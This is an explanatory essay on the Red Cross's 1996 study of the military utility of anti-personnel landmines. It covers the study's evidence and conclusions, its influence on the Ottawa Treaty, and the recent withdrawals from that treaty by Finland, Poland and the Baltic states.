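# The 1996 Red Cross study "Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?" and the testing of military necessity claims

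## The claim that armies needed anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines are small devices that explode when a person steps on, touches or comes close to them. Armies and insurgents laid them in many wars of the twentieth century, and they can stay live for decades after the fighting ends. In 1994 the US State Department estimated that there were about 84 million uncleared landmines of all types in 64 countries, with some 2,000 victims a month. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. Before the treaty, most defence ministries wanted to keep these mines, arguing that their soldiers could not do without them.

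The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps the victims of war and promotes the law of war, set out to check that claim. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), with the subtitle *Friend or Foe?*, compares the military case for the weapon with its record in 26 conflicts since 1940. The claim has since returned: five states have recently moved to leave the treaty, citing national security and military necessity, according to Tollefsen and Evans, in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*

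### What armies expected of the mine

The victim sets off a mine by pressing on it, pulling a tripwire, trying to move it or passing an electronic sensor, whereas a gunner chooses when and where to fire a shell. An anti-tank mine holds between 2 and 9 kg of explosive and needs roughly 100 to 300 kg of pressure, so a person on foot will usually not set it off. An anti-personnel mine holds 10 to 250 grams and needs only 5 to 50 kg. Blast mines lie on or just under the surface and explode underfoot. Fragmentation mines, usually on tripwires, throw metal over a wide area, and one type jumps to about stomach height before exploding. From the 1950s manufacturers increasingly used plastic, and some modern blast mines contain so little metal that a detector can hardly find them.

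Armies introduced anti-tank mines in the First World War, soon after the tank itself, but soldiers could easily lift the early models out of the ground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 briefing for the US Congress, designers responded by developing anti-personnel mines. Engineers mixed the two types so that anyone clearing a path by hand risked losing a foot or a leg.

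Commanders mainly wanted mines to delay an attack. A belt of mines breaks up an attacking formation and steers it ("canalises" it, in military language) towards ground that the defender's artillery, tank guns and aircraft are ready to hit. The defender has to watch the belt and keep it under fire, or the attacker can open a lane through it undisturbed. Away from the front, governments put mines around camps, bridges, airports and power lines, and along borders to stop infiltrators. From the 1960s, aircraft, artillery and rockets could scatter mines at a distance, so attackers could use them too, for instance to block an enemy's retreat.

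The US Army argued that landmines were a "force multiplier", which allowed it to field a "smaller, more capable power projection army". The reasoning was that mines make a force's other weapons more effective. If a minefield holds an attacking company in the open for twenty minutes instead of ten, the defender's guns can fire about twice as many rounds at it, so the defender needs fewer troops and guns.

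 reported a common assumption that anti-personnel mines were "worth one hundred soldiers", and RFE/RL's source added that they slowed units through fear as well as injury. That figure covers the mine's whole effect, however. Its added value, meaning what it contributes beyond what the same force would achieve without it, could be much smaller, since anti-tank mines, wire and ditches in the same belt might have cost the attacker most of those twenty minutes anyway.

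### Useful, necessary and lawful

Military utility is how much a weapon helps the side that uses it, after allowing for the money and labour it requires and for that side's own casualties and lost freedom of movement. Military necessity is a legal principle that allows only the force a legitimate military purpose requires, and only where no other rule forbids that force. Doswald-Beck and Herby write in *Land Mines* (1995) that humanitarian law seeks to reduce suffering to "the minimum necessary" for legitimate military objectives. Evidence that a weapon works is therefore not enough to establish that an army needs it.

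The oldest treaty on a specific weapon illustrates the difference between utility and added value. In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a human body. It disabled soldiers no better than an ordinary bullet but caused much worse injuries. Nineteen governments renounced it in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Maresca and Maslen explain in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines* that the declaration balanced the weapon's military value against humanitarian considerations. The bullet had utility but no added value over an ordinary one, so the extra suffering it caused served no purpose.

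A weapon can also be useful and still be unlawful. In a report for the coming negotiations on mines, the ICRC (1994) observed that when governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, most delegates called the weapons barbaric and did not carefully weigh military necessity against suffering.

Two rules of customary law, which binds all states regardless of which treaties they have joined, applied to anti-personnel mines. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it prohibits indiscriminate attacks and weapons. The other rule prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which the ICRC read as covering any weapon whose damaging effects are disproportionate to its military purpose. Evidence of military utility matters most to this second rule, because judging whether the effects are disproportionate requires some idea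 of what the weapon achieves. Under the rule of distinction, an inherently indiscriminate weapon is unlawful however well it works. A child's step sets off a mine just as a soldier's does, but defenders of mines answered that fencing, marking and mapping a minefield keeps civilians out, so whether the weapon is indiscriminate depends on how soldiers use it.

Protocol II of the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was based on the same idea. It required parties to direct mines only at military objectives, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and record the location of pre-planned minefields. Parties could scatter mines from a distance only if they recorded the mines' location or the mines had a neutralising mechanism.

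The protocol had large gaps. It did not apply to internal conflicts, where most mine use took place. It permitted undetectable mines, did not clearly assign responsibility for clearance, and had no transfer controls or monitoring system. By the end of 1995, only 57 states had joined the convention, compared with 186 for the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

### The dispute, 1994 to 1996

In January 1994, the ICRC brought military experts to Geneva for three days to discuss the military utility of anti-personnel mines. Most were career soldiers who specialised in engineering and knew current doctrine well. They wrote their own conclusions, which the ICRC published as *Symposium d'experts militaires sur l'utilité militaire des mines antipersonnel*. They called the anti-personnel mine the most cost-effective system available to the military and said it was always alert, was unaffected by weather,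 and needed no maintenance once in place. The 1996 study disputes the claim about maintenance. The experts also counted the psychological effect of mutilation on a victim's comrades as an advantage.

They then compared the mine with possible substitutes, judging each against a list of military purposes and costs. Their overall judgments were as follows.

| System | Meets military requirements | Cost-effective | Grave problems after the war |
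|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barbed wire | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ditches | Partly | Partly | No |
| Improvised explosive devices | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Flooding or mud | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Supporting fire from the ground | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Air support | Partly | No | Yes |

The experts concluded that the military did not regard the substitutes as viable. By the ICRC's later account, they also agreed unanimously that the mine remained a legitimate weapon. But in their detailed ratings, they judged that fire from the ground could delay, channel and disrupt an enemy and inflict losses, just as mines could. They marked it down largely because it was expensive, used a lot of ammunition and depended on visibility. These are good reasons of cost and convenience for an army to prefer mines, but they do not by themselves show that mines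 are necessary. As evidence, the experts cited military experience and unnamed "studies and simulations".

In February 1994 the ICRC called for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. It argued that rules on their use had failed because they wrongly assumed that fighters would obey them and that obedience would spare civilians. It urged governments to return to banning outright those weapons whose effects are particularly cruel and "whose use is not indispensable". The precedent of 1925 suggested that governments could outlaw a weapon without settling its military value, but limiting bans to dispensable weapons allowed any defence ministry to reply that anti-personnel mines were indispensable.

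Many people claimed that armies needed anti-personnel mines. In October 1994 the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, said he had been told that a ban was "utopian" (Sheridan, 1994, *Britain helps to block a global ban on mines*). According to *Toward a global ban on landmines* (1995), Cyrus Vance, who led the US delegation to a UN meeting on mine clearance in July 1995, admitted that officials in Washington disagreed about the mines' military utility but still called an outright ban impossible.

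The conference to review the CCW opened in Vienna that September. The British minister David Davis said that most countries regarded landmines as "a legitimate means of defence" if armies used them responsibly. China's delegate called them effective defensive weapons, especially for developing countries, and Cuba's delegate defended the minefields around the US base at Guantánamo. The United States accepted elimination as an ultimate goal but tied it to the development of "viable alternatives". The United Nations (1995) press summary of that day's debate records no defender of mines citing a battle in which they made a difference. The only appeal to combat experience in the summary came from an opponent of mines, Colombia's delegate, who quoted Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps. Gray knew of no case in Korea, south-east Asia or Panama in which mines would have made the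 difference between victory and defeat.

Negotiators in Vienna agreed to ban blinding laser weapons but did not change the rules on mines. They met again in Geneva in January 1996 to discuss only technical and military issues. The United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996) shows that they remained far apart, with proposals for the transition to new standards ranging from three to 17 years. Britain had said in Vienna that self-destructing mines could achieve a failure rate of one in a thousand, but delegations in Geneva seemed ready to accept one in ten, though many wanted one in twenty.

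Stated military requirements also shifted during these talks. In January 1994 most of the ICRC's experts wanted scattered mines to be able to stay active for at least twelve months, and called any shorter compulsory limit militarily unacceptable. Twenty months later the United States proposed a limit of 30 days, with a back-up that would disable any surviving mine within 120 days. The change suggests that outsiders had reason to ask how armies arrived at such figures, though it does not prove that the original requirement was unfounded.

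### Who had to prove what

The ICRC complained that most states had not supported their assertions with facts, and that the format of the talks left no room for a reasoned debate about them. It could find no systematic study, by any professional military organisation or analyst, of whether anti-personnel mines had performed as expected in combat. The US Army did cite specific wars to support its claim that the mines saved American lives. Its August 1995 briefing listed both world wars, Korea and the Gulf, but not Viet Nam.

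The ICRC was not in a strong position either. It based its call for a ban on what its medical staff had witnessed, according to its *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines* (1997). This was good evidence of the harm mines did to people, but not of their military value, which the ICRC had nonetheless described as "limited" in 1994, two years before its study appeared.

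But because the conference sought consensus, a government could hold up a restriction just by saying its forces needed mines, while advocates of a ban had to argue against expertise that armies claimed for themselves. Asking for combat records obliged the defenders of mines to answer. Nobody seriously disputed the harm to civilians, and the experts of January 1994 had themselves ranked mines among the worst systems for their effects after a war. The defence was that military need outweighed this harm. Someone who uses need to excuse a known harm can reasonably be asked to show the need, particularly when they also hold most of the war diaries and casualty returns. And if mines had mattered as much as armies said, more than fifty years of heavy use should have left some evidence of it.

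A defence ministry could reply that a mistaken ban would lead to soldiers' deaths, so those who want to ban a weapon should first prove that an army can do without it. It could add that deterrence is hard to document, because battle reports do not describe attacks that a minefield discouraged. The ICRC also found that military historians had rarely thought the effects of mines worth recording in detail. This could mean that mines had little effect, or that nobody measured the effect they had. These objections limit what an outsider can conclude from published records, but armies should still search their own.

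No legal rule required governments to show that they needed the mines. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but mines had been in service for decades, and the article does not require a government to publish its reasoning. The ICRC could apply only political pressure. It had no access to classified material, and at the front of its study it asked for further case studies that would "corroborate or contradict" its findings.

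## How the study was made and what it found

The study began as a short pamphlet. Late in 1995 Peter Herby of the ICRC's legal division asked Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, to help set out the advantages and disadvantages of anti-personnel mines. Blagden had served 34 years in the Royal Engineers and had taught staff officers why mines were useful. From 1992 to 1995 he was the United Nations' senior adviser on mine clearance. In a 2004 talk in Vilnius, which the ICRC sponsored, Blagden called his move from teaching the use of mines to advising against it "quite a conversion".

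### Sources and authors

According to the preface to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), Blagden wrote the main text, and Herby and Louise Doswald-Beck of the legal division provided editorial support. They used only open sources. The military historian Geoffrey Best searched major military libraries in November and December 1995 but found almost no analysis of what anti-personnel mines had achieved in battle. Blagden therefore worked from official histories, soldiers' memoirs, human rights reports and notes from the field. Nine of the 26 entries in the survey cite mainly Blagden's own visits, most of them made for the UN.

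An adviser who arrives after a war can see whether anyone marked, mapped or cleared the minefields, but not whether they delayed an attack. The entries on Chad, Liberia, Georgia and the war between Ecuador and Peru don't describe the mines' effect on the fighting, and the Liberian entry mentions only anti-tank mines. The survey therefore covers how armies used mines in many wars, but what the mines achieved in far fewer.

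On 12 and 13 February 1996 the ICRC brought eight serving and retired officers to Geneva, from Britain, Canada, India, the Netherlands, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Zimbabwe. They added material to the text and unanimously agreed its conclusions, in their personal capacity. Blagden was one of the eight, and at least four of the others had supplied evidence for the survey. Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had already renounced or suspended their use of anti-personnel mines, and nobody came from the United States, Russia or China. Participants at the ICRC's 1994 symposium had unanimously defended the mines, so the choice of officers may have affected the result, but several of the eight had direct experience of laying mines, clearing them or fighting without them.

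The study examines whether armies used mines as law and doctrine require, whether the mines affected the outcome of wars, what drawbacks they had for the forces that laid them, and whether anything could replace them.

### Rules on paper and in the field

The NATO standard STANAG 2036 requires member armies to fence, mark, record and map their minefields. The ICRC found few wars in which any army had done so consistently. In Korea, Chinese shelling and heavy rain wrecked the markings. In Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), each engineer squadron developed its own methods, so engineers from one could not safely enter another's minefield. No party to the war in Mozambique marked its mined areas. Where fences survived a war, villagers often took the posts and wire for housing or livestock pens.

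The wars between India and Pakistan were the main exception. Both armies mapped their minefields carefully, made the maps available afterwards and soon lifted the mines. Civilian casualties were reportedly negligible, although a few engineers were hurt during clearance. The panel concluded that armies had followed traditional doctrine only under the following conditions, which these wars fit better than any others in the survey:

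- Both sides had disciplined professional armies, and the war was short and international.
- The front was fairly static.
- Mines were not a major component of the conflict.
- The armies had the time and resources to mark, monitor and maintain the minefields.
- The land was valuable enough to ensure that someone cleared it. In this case much of it was farmland.
- Both sides could afford to clear the mines without delay.
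- Governments had the political will to limit the use of mines.

Few wars meet all of these conditions. The India–Pakistan wars are the best example of responsible use, but their minefields contributed only marginally to the outcome, according to an account based largely on a report by Major General Dipankar Banerjee, the Indian member of the panel.

### Did the mines change anything?

Iraq's defence of Kuwait in 1991 is the most striking case in the survey. The ICRC estimated that Iraq laid 9 million mines, on the beaches and in belts to the south and west. US planners had calculated that the 1st Infantry Division would need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two. Coalition forces drove around most of the minefields and breached the others with tank-mounted ploughs and explosive hoses. In one American brigade the infantry never had to leave their vehicles. Anti-personnel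 mines are supposed to stop soldiers from lifting anti-tank mines by hand, which the coalition forces were not trying to do.

The figure of 9 million is doubtful, though the ICRC has since repeated it in a news release. In *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (1999), a research note for Canada's defence department, Roy and Friesen put the number laid at more than 500,000, out of a reported Iraqi stock of 10 million. Blagden also wrote that few, if any, reported Coalition casualties were due to mines. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave a higher count in *Military Operations* (2002), which attributes 81 of the 1,364 American casualties (6%) to mines.

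Roy and Friesen attribute the Iraqi failure partly to poor defence. Bombing had weakened the forward units, the Iraqis were reluctant to patrol their barriers, and the Coalition did most of its breaching without coming under fire. Doctrine already held that a minefield needs covering fire. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that a well-equipped army can quickly cross a weakly defended minefield, but weaker evidence about a strongly defended one. It also shows that professional estimates of mines' effects could be wrong by a factor of nine.

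From 1974 the Rhodesian army laid minefields along the borders with Zambia and Mozambique to keep out lightly equipped guerrillas. Infiltrators with shovels could get through the original 25-metre-wide belt in about two hours. The army widened it to 300 metres and then to 2 kilometres, but people still crossed. At first soldiers watched one 359 km stretch and kept it under fire, but they stopped after a few months because they could not cover the whole length.

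Vernon Joynt, a South African mine-clearance specialist, gave the ICRC an estimate that helps to explain why such belts failed. At three anti-personnel mines per metre of front, a person crossing has about a 10% chance of stepping on one. The ICRC did not extend this estimate to groups, but if ten people cross independently, the chance that all of them avoid the mines is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of at least one detonation is therefore about 65%, and on average one of the ten steps on a mine.

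In a real crossing, each person's risk depends partly on the others. People who walk in their leader's footsteps run less risk, while a tripwire mine can injure several at once. Training also affects the risk, and Banerjee estimated that well-trained troops suffered only 1 to 3% casualties when breaching minefields in the India–Pakistan wars. At those rates, a group of ten would have a 10 to 26% chance of at least one casualty.

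A group prepared to lose one person in ten will usually get most of its members across a minefield. But a garrison close enough to hear an explosion could find a 65% chance of one very useful, and people who stop to probe for mines lose time. The minefield then serves mainly as an alarm, which is of little use if no one responds. According to instructions from the Commonwealth division in Korea, quoted by Roy and Friesen, other ways of raising an alarm, such as trip flares, were equally efficient by day and more efficient by night. If that is right, mines added little even as a warning system.

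### Costs to the side that laid them

Minefields need constant maintenance, as South African forces found. Around the army's camps, mines shifted by as much as 30 cm, and some floated to the surface after heavy rain. Animals wandered in and set off mines, so soldiers had to enter the minefields to remove the carcasses and replace the mines, and some soldiers had accidents. The ICRC later heard that Jordan had also suffered significant casualties while maintaining its minefields.

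In 1988 South African commanders planned a 30 km barrier of mines and ditches in northern Namibia to delay a possible attack by Cuban forces. Their engineers talked them out of it. The work would have taken months and cost millions, the army could not have kept the whole barrier under observation and fire, and an attacker could have driven around it in an estimated 30 minutes. The army relied instead on intelligence, early warning and a higher state of readiness. Because the minefield was never laid, the case shows only how one army's engineers judged its value. But they were mine specialists planning for a specific threat, so their advice is better evidence than a general statement of doctrine.

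Mines also killed the soldiers they were meant to protect. In Korea, Australian troops walked into an unmarked minefield that Canadians had laid around an outpost. The ICRC, citing Australia's official history, gives five casualties, while Roy and Friesen give fifty for what appears to be the same incident. Some patrols in Korea were so afraid of the safe lanes through their own minefields that they stopped at the edge, which left the position less secure. The Viet Cong stole American mines and laid them again. Blagden wrote that US forces lost many men to mines that were probably American, but gave no number.

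Roy and Friesen report that mines caused 34 of the 1,788 American casualties in a US Army medical survey on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944, and that American mines caused 33 of those 34. One campaign cannot establish a general rate, and the count does not show how many Japanese attacks the mines hindered, but it does show why an assessment of military utility has to subtract the user's own losses.

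### Doing without them

The ICRC gave examples of armies that had fought without anti-personnel mines. The Philippine armed forces relied on mobility, intelligence, barbed wire, trenches and munitions that soldiers fired when they saw a target. They thought mines would lose them the support of villagers. Zimbabwe's army used patrols, ambushes and reaction forces to guard the road, railway and oil pipeline of the Beira corridor in Mozambique. Many of its soldiers had used mines as insurgents before 1980. South Africa had a border system in which sensors alerted a soldier, who decided whether to fire.

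These cases prove that an army can operate without anti-personnel mines, but not that it can operate equally well. Insurgents repeatedly sabotaged the Beira corridor until the war ended in 1992, and nobody knows whether minefields would have reduced the damage. Blagden acknowledged that British and American studies had found no obvious alternative to mines. Barbed wire under covering fire could delay troops for as long as mines could, but it took a lot of labour to put up and maintain. No single substitute did everything that armies wanted mines to do, though Blagden doubted that mines did all of it themselves.

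### The eight conclusions

The panel's conclusions were, in shortened form:

1. Published military studies have paid little attention to the value of mines, and barely any to what anti-personnel mines add to anti-tank mines.
2. The available material does not support the claim that anti-personnel mines are indispensable or of high military value, although they can be very effective for harassing and controlling civilians.
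3. Border minefields are expensive and dangerous to maintain and have not prevented infiltration. Armies have rarely marked and mapped mines effectively, and mines have cost their users more than is generally acknowledged.
4. Anti-tank mines have military value, but that of anti-personnel mines is questionable. There are few historical examples of their protecting anti-tank mines effectively.
5. Mines scattered from a distance will not significantly hinder professional armies and will almost certainly cause many more civilian casualties, even if they are designed to self-destruct.
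6. Some alternatives exist, and governments should pursue more of them instead of new mine technology.
7. Better clearance technology should make anti-personnel mines progressively less useful.
8. The human cost far outweighs the limited military utility, so governments should urgently pursue a ban.

The best-supported claim is that the evidence does not show mines to be indispensable, since this requires only that the defenders of mines had failed to prove their case. The executive summary goes further, stating that mines "usually had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities". This needs stronger evidence because it is a claim about what happened in the wars themselves.

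### How far the evidence goes

Deciding a war is a very high standard for a weapon as small as an anti-personnel mine. Roy and Friesen agree that these mines did not win battles alone, but add that "the same could be said for any other weapon". Most armies claimed only that mines delay attackers, cause casualties and save troops. The ICRC accepted that they could have "marginal tactical value" in certain demanding conditions. It also quoted the British general Sir Hugh Beach, who told Parliament in 1995 that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more useful and slightly increased the casualties suffered in breaching them. The size of this tactical effect remains in dispute, and the outcomes of whole wars are too crude a measure to settle it.

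Some published evidence supported the tactical value of mines. Roy and Friesen describe a defended minefield on the Naktong perimeter in Korea, where the defenders counted 113 enemy casualties in a two-hour attack. They also cite Major David Campbell's account of a withdrawal in which rifles and machine guns failed to halt a North Korean assault but "the mines stopped them cold". Campbell estimated that mines and automatic weapons together killed or wounded 500 attackers. These are participants' recollections, and covering fire contributed to the results. But the accounts appeared in a 1955 book, and Blagden, who judged the results in Korea to be mixed, does not cite them in his survey. A fair test of tactical value would have to include cases of this kind.

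The survey itself contains two awkward cases. Blagden wrote that Viet Cong mines probably did not affect the outcome in Vietnam, except by adding to casualties and their political effect at home. That exception is large because public opinion mattered so much in that war. According to figures in Roy and Friesen, mines and booby traps caused 11% of American deaths and 15% of wounds between January 1965 and June 1970. Blagden also wrote that mines in Mozambique worsened the starvation that later brought the rebel leadership to negotiate. No army could cite starvation as a legitimate military benefit, but it did affect how the war ended.

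Gaps in the records weaken the arguments both for and against the military value of anti-personnel mines. Roy and Friesen note that postponed operations and disrupted plans are hard to capture in statistics. Even for the Gulf War, the GAO found that many US records on mines and casualties had been lost or destroyed, or were incomplete or contradictory. Blagden could not compare similar battles fought with and without anti-personnel mines, and usually could not separate their effect from that of the anti-tank mines beside them. The study also shows signs of haste, dating the Gulf War to 1992 and the Falklands War to 1983, each a year late.

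The ICRC already favoured a ban when it commissioned the study. Much of the evidence still came from official histories and from officers with no obvious reason to belittle their own weapons. But a sponsor with a settled position may look less hard for contrary cases, so the omission of the Korean accounts matters more than it otherwise would. In 2004 Blagden gave the milder verdict that mines had "some military value" and some military liabilities, and that their overall value was questionable.

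The call for a ban rests on a moral and political judgement as well as on military facts. Officers can judge from experience how long a minefield delays a company, but they have no special authority on how to weigh that delay against civilian deaths and amputations. Someone could therefore accept every military finding in the study and still oppose a ban, or support one despite thinking mines quite useful.

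The ICRC printed one objection directly after the survey. Blagden had written that none of the armies in Vietnam, including Australia's, kept full records of their minefields. In a letter of 17 May 1996, Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, replied that Australian forces had recorded, fenced and marked their minefields, and had cleared them before leaving. Copies of the records were in the army's archives. The ICRC left Blagden's sentence unchanged despite the evidence McLachlan cited.

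McLachlan's letter defended the way Australia laid its mines, but not their usefulness. General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, recalled that the Australians laid some 20,000 anti-personnel mines in Phuoc Tuy province. The minefield had good records, but South Vietnamese militia failed to guard it, and the Viet Cong took roughly half the mines for their own use. Tollefsen and Evans attribute 55 Australian deaths and some 250 injuries between 1967 and 1971 to mines from this minefield, about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

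## What the study changed, and how its findings have held up

After the Geneva meeting, the ICRC invited other commanders to endorse the panel's eight conclusions. By 1 August 1997 the conclusions had 55 signatories from 19 countries, including the eight original signatories. The ICRC printed their names in a revised annex to the study, seven weeks before governments adopted the text of the Ottawa Treaty.

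### The endorsements

Some of the new signatories were very senior. General Sir Peter de la Billière had commanded British forces in the Gulf War. Jacques Saulnier, Paul Manson and Fathi Abu Taleb had been the top military officers of France, Canada and Jordan, and General Arturo Enrile was still chief of staff in the Philippines. A defence ministry could not easily dismiss these officers as ignorant of what soldiers need.

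The 47 officers who signed after the meeting were a more mixed group. Of these, 37 had retired, and 19 came from just two countries, Peru and Slovenia. Several had served as military lawyers or doctors, or in navies and air forces. No officers from the United States, Russia or China signed. All 55 signatories acted in a personal capacity and did not have to supply their own evidence.

The endorsements therefore show that senior officers could reject anti-personnel mines and remain respectable, but not how many did. The experts of January 1994 had been just as unanimous in defending the mines. Since both views had military support, the evidence behind the conclusions matters more than the number of signatures.

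### Seminars in Harare and Manila

The ICRC also presented the findings to governments. At a meeting in Harare in April 1997, defence and foreign affairs officials from 12 countries discussed the mines' military utility and human cost (Maresca 2009, *ICRC Regional Seminar for States of the Southern Africa Development Community (SADC)*).

Asian governments were harder to persuade. Few were ready to support a total ban, and they had hardly discussed the problem with one another, according to Maresca (2009) in *Anti-Personnel Mines*. In July 1997 the ICRC, the Philippine government and the Philippine Red Cross brought military and strategic analysts to Manila for four days. Twenty-five participants from 14 countries signed a final declaration urging Asian states to ban the mines at home and join the negotiations for a treaty. Blagden and Banerjee signed again, as did officers from Pakistan,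 Indonesia and Malaysia.

The declaration repeats much of the 1996 text but weakens its claims, apparently because a wider group of analysts could agree only on a more cautious version. The Geneva panel had concluded that border minefields did not prevent infiltration, but the Manila participants agreed only that they "have not always proved successful". The Manila participants also thought that alternatives worked "under certain circumstances", and that the human cost of mines had outweighed their military utility in most conflicts.

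Three participants, from China, Japan and South Korea, did not sign. According to a footnote beside the Chinese and South Korean names, some participants shared the humanitarian concerns but wanted restrictions introduced step by step, according to conditions in their own countries. China, South Korea, India and Pakistan have not joined the treaty, although analysts from India and Pakistan signed in Manila.

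### Influence on the Ottawa Treaty

The study was written for talks among the parties to the CCW, who tightened Protocol II on 3 May 1996, less than three months after the panel met, but left anti-personnel mines legal. Progress toward a ban came from Canada, which held its own conference in Ottawa that October. The ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* says that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the conference by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines immediately supported him. Governments adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and more than 120 signed it that December.

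Canada's initiative left fewer governments to persuade. A government that insisted on keeping its mines could hold up everyone else in the CCW, but it could only stay out of the Ottawa negotiations. The other states could therefore ban the weapon without settling whether any army needed it. The United States never joined the treaty, arguing that it still needed the mines on the Korean peninsula, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

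Several other causes of the ban came before the study. The ICRC had called for a ban in 1994, and campaigners, journalists and parliaments had pushed governments into reviewing the CCW. Some governments, including Canada's, had renounced or suspended their use of the mines.

People close to the subject disagree about how useful the negotiators thought the mines were. Tollefsen and Evans, who both work for the ICRC, list three motives for the treaty: the inhumanity of the weapon, the advocacy of people who had seen its effects, and the view that it had very limited military utility. Roy and Friesen wrote in 1999 that the international community acknowledged the mines' utility but considered the harm to people grave enough to require a complete ban. Each account may be true of some governments.

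It is well documented that the ICRC circulated the study, officials discussed it and officers endorsed it. The ICRC kept citing its military experts' research when it explained the treaty to governments. But the claim that the study changed any government's decision is an inference. The study probably helped most where a minister already favoured a ban and needed to answer the generals' objections. It seems to have made little difference where a government expected to fight a land war with mines, as in Korea.

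### Two later assessments

Canada's defence department looked at the evidence again because, having given up the mines, it needed to know what its army had lost and whether to replace it. Roy and Friesen's historical survey was the first of three planned reports on that question. It was a research note, a less formal category than the department's main reports, and did not represent official policy. Like Blagden, Roy and Friesen worked largely from published histories, but they did not have to argue for or against the ban, since Canada had already ratified it.

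They concluded that a combination of tanks, aircraft, artillery, mortars and machine guns was "equally, if not more, efficient" and could replace anti-personnel mines. A sufficiently determined attacker could overcome the mines, but they did make movement difficult for small units, especially when laid with anti-tank mines, and they affected the pace of operations. In other words, the mines were useful but added little to what other weapons could do. This supports the ICRC's claim that armies could do without them, but not the stronger impression that they achieved almost nothing.

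Roy and Friesen also recorded evidence against the panel's predictions about scattered mines and better clearance. The US Army concluded after the Gulf War that it had no way to counter scattered mines if it met them away from a planned breach. Roy and Friesen took this as a sign that scattered and well-defended minefields could become much more effective. They quoted an American officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Bruce Gombar, as saying that mine technology was "way ahead" of the means of dealing with it.

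They added that in guerrilla wars, governments used mines to protect settlements and railways, and guerrillas tended to move on to easier targets. Such local protection could matter a great deal to a garrison without affecting who won the war, which was the main test in the ICRC's executive summary.

In 2004 ten officers from eight countries reviewed the study during a conference of the treaty's members in Nairobi. They went further than the 1996 panel, which had accepted that the mines had limited utility. According to the ICRC's record of the meeting, they called the mines as obsolete as the sword, the pike and the horse, and found no circumstances that could justify using them.

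In the same record, the officers also said that studies since 1996 had found a role for anti-personnel mines, though one that other weapons could fill. They acknowledged that the mines might have marginal value in limited situations. Their absolute verdict therefore depends on weighing that value against civilian suffering, as well as on military judgement. One of the officers had endorsed the 1996 study and another had signed the Manila declaration, so the group wasn't a fresh sample of military opinion.

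A case from the Gulf War supports the panel's warning that mines restrict the army that uses them. Coalition aircraft scattered mines on Iraqi airfields, bridges and supply routes. Coalition troops were then ordered to keep away from those areas, apparently because nobody knew exactly where the mines were.

Another of the officers' arguments is weak. None of the treaty's 144 members was known to have given high priority to developing alternatives to anti-personnel mines, and the officers took this as confirmation that armies no longer needed alternatives. But governments also neglect equipment when money is short or they do not expect a war. Two of the ten officers were retired Ukrainians, and Ukraine was later at war on some of the most heavily mined land in the world.

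### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of leaving the treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains that a withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is in an armed conflict at that point. All five withdrawals are now in force, the last since February 2026. They are the first in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. New members have partly offset the withdrawals, and the treaty now has 162 member states.

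Ukraine has stayed in the treaty but says it can suspend some of its obligations while at war. The Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls this unlawful under the treaty. Ukraine probably chose suspension because a state already at war cannot leave until the war is over. The same rule gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to leave before any war began if they thought they might ever want the mines.

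The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing" from the landmine treaty and cited the growing military threat from Russia, according to Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. A greater threat strengthens the case for any weapon that works, because a country is more likely to need it. But if mines would save almost no soldiers in a war, even a large increase in the threat adds very little to the case for them. Evidence of Russia's intentions is not evidence of how many soldiers mines would save.

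### Finland

Finland is a good test because it has made the opposite decision before. It joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed more than a million anti-personnel mines, most of them by 2015. Its border with Russia, about 1,340 km long, is the same as it was then. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the Finnish government has changed its view of Russia, which has since invaded Ukraine and is rebuilding its forces near NATO's northern flank.

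The Finnish army now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026), which draws on the Finnish forces' magazine, describes two types, one set off by pressure and the other by a tripwire. Finland hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s. In peacetime the mines will stay in warehouses.

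Keeping the mines in storage removes several of the ICRC's objections. Much of its evidence on border minefields came from permanent belts like Rhodesia's, which needed upkeep and had long unwatched stretches. Finland does not propose to build such a belt, and a million mines would hardly be enough for one. At three mines per metre of front, the density Vernon Joynt used for his estimate, they would cover about 333 km, or a quarter of the border, and a person crossing that stretch would have only a 10% chance of stepping on one. The mines would make more sense on a few likely routes of attack, covered by troops and guns.

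That brings the Finnish case close to the "marginal tactical value" that the ICRC accepted mines could have under demanding conditions. Finland can meet some of those conditions by itself, by training its engineers, mapping the minefields and paying for clearance afterwards. It cannot ensure that a war would be short (the war in Ukraine has already lasted more than four years), that the front would stay still or that Russian troops would follow the rules.

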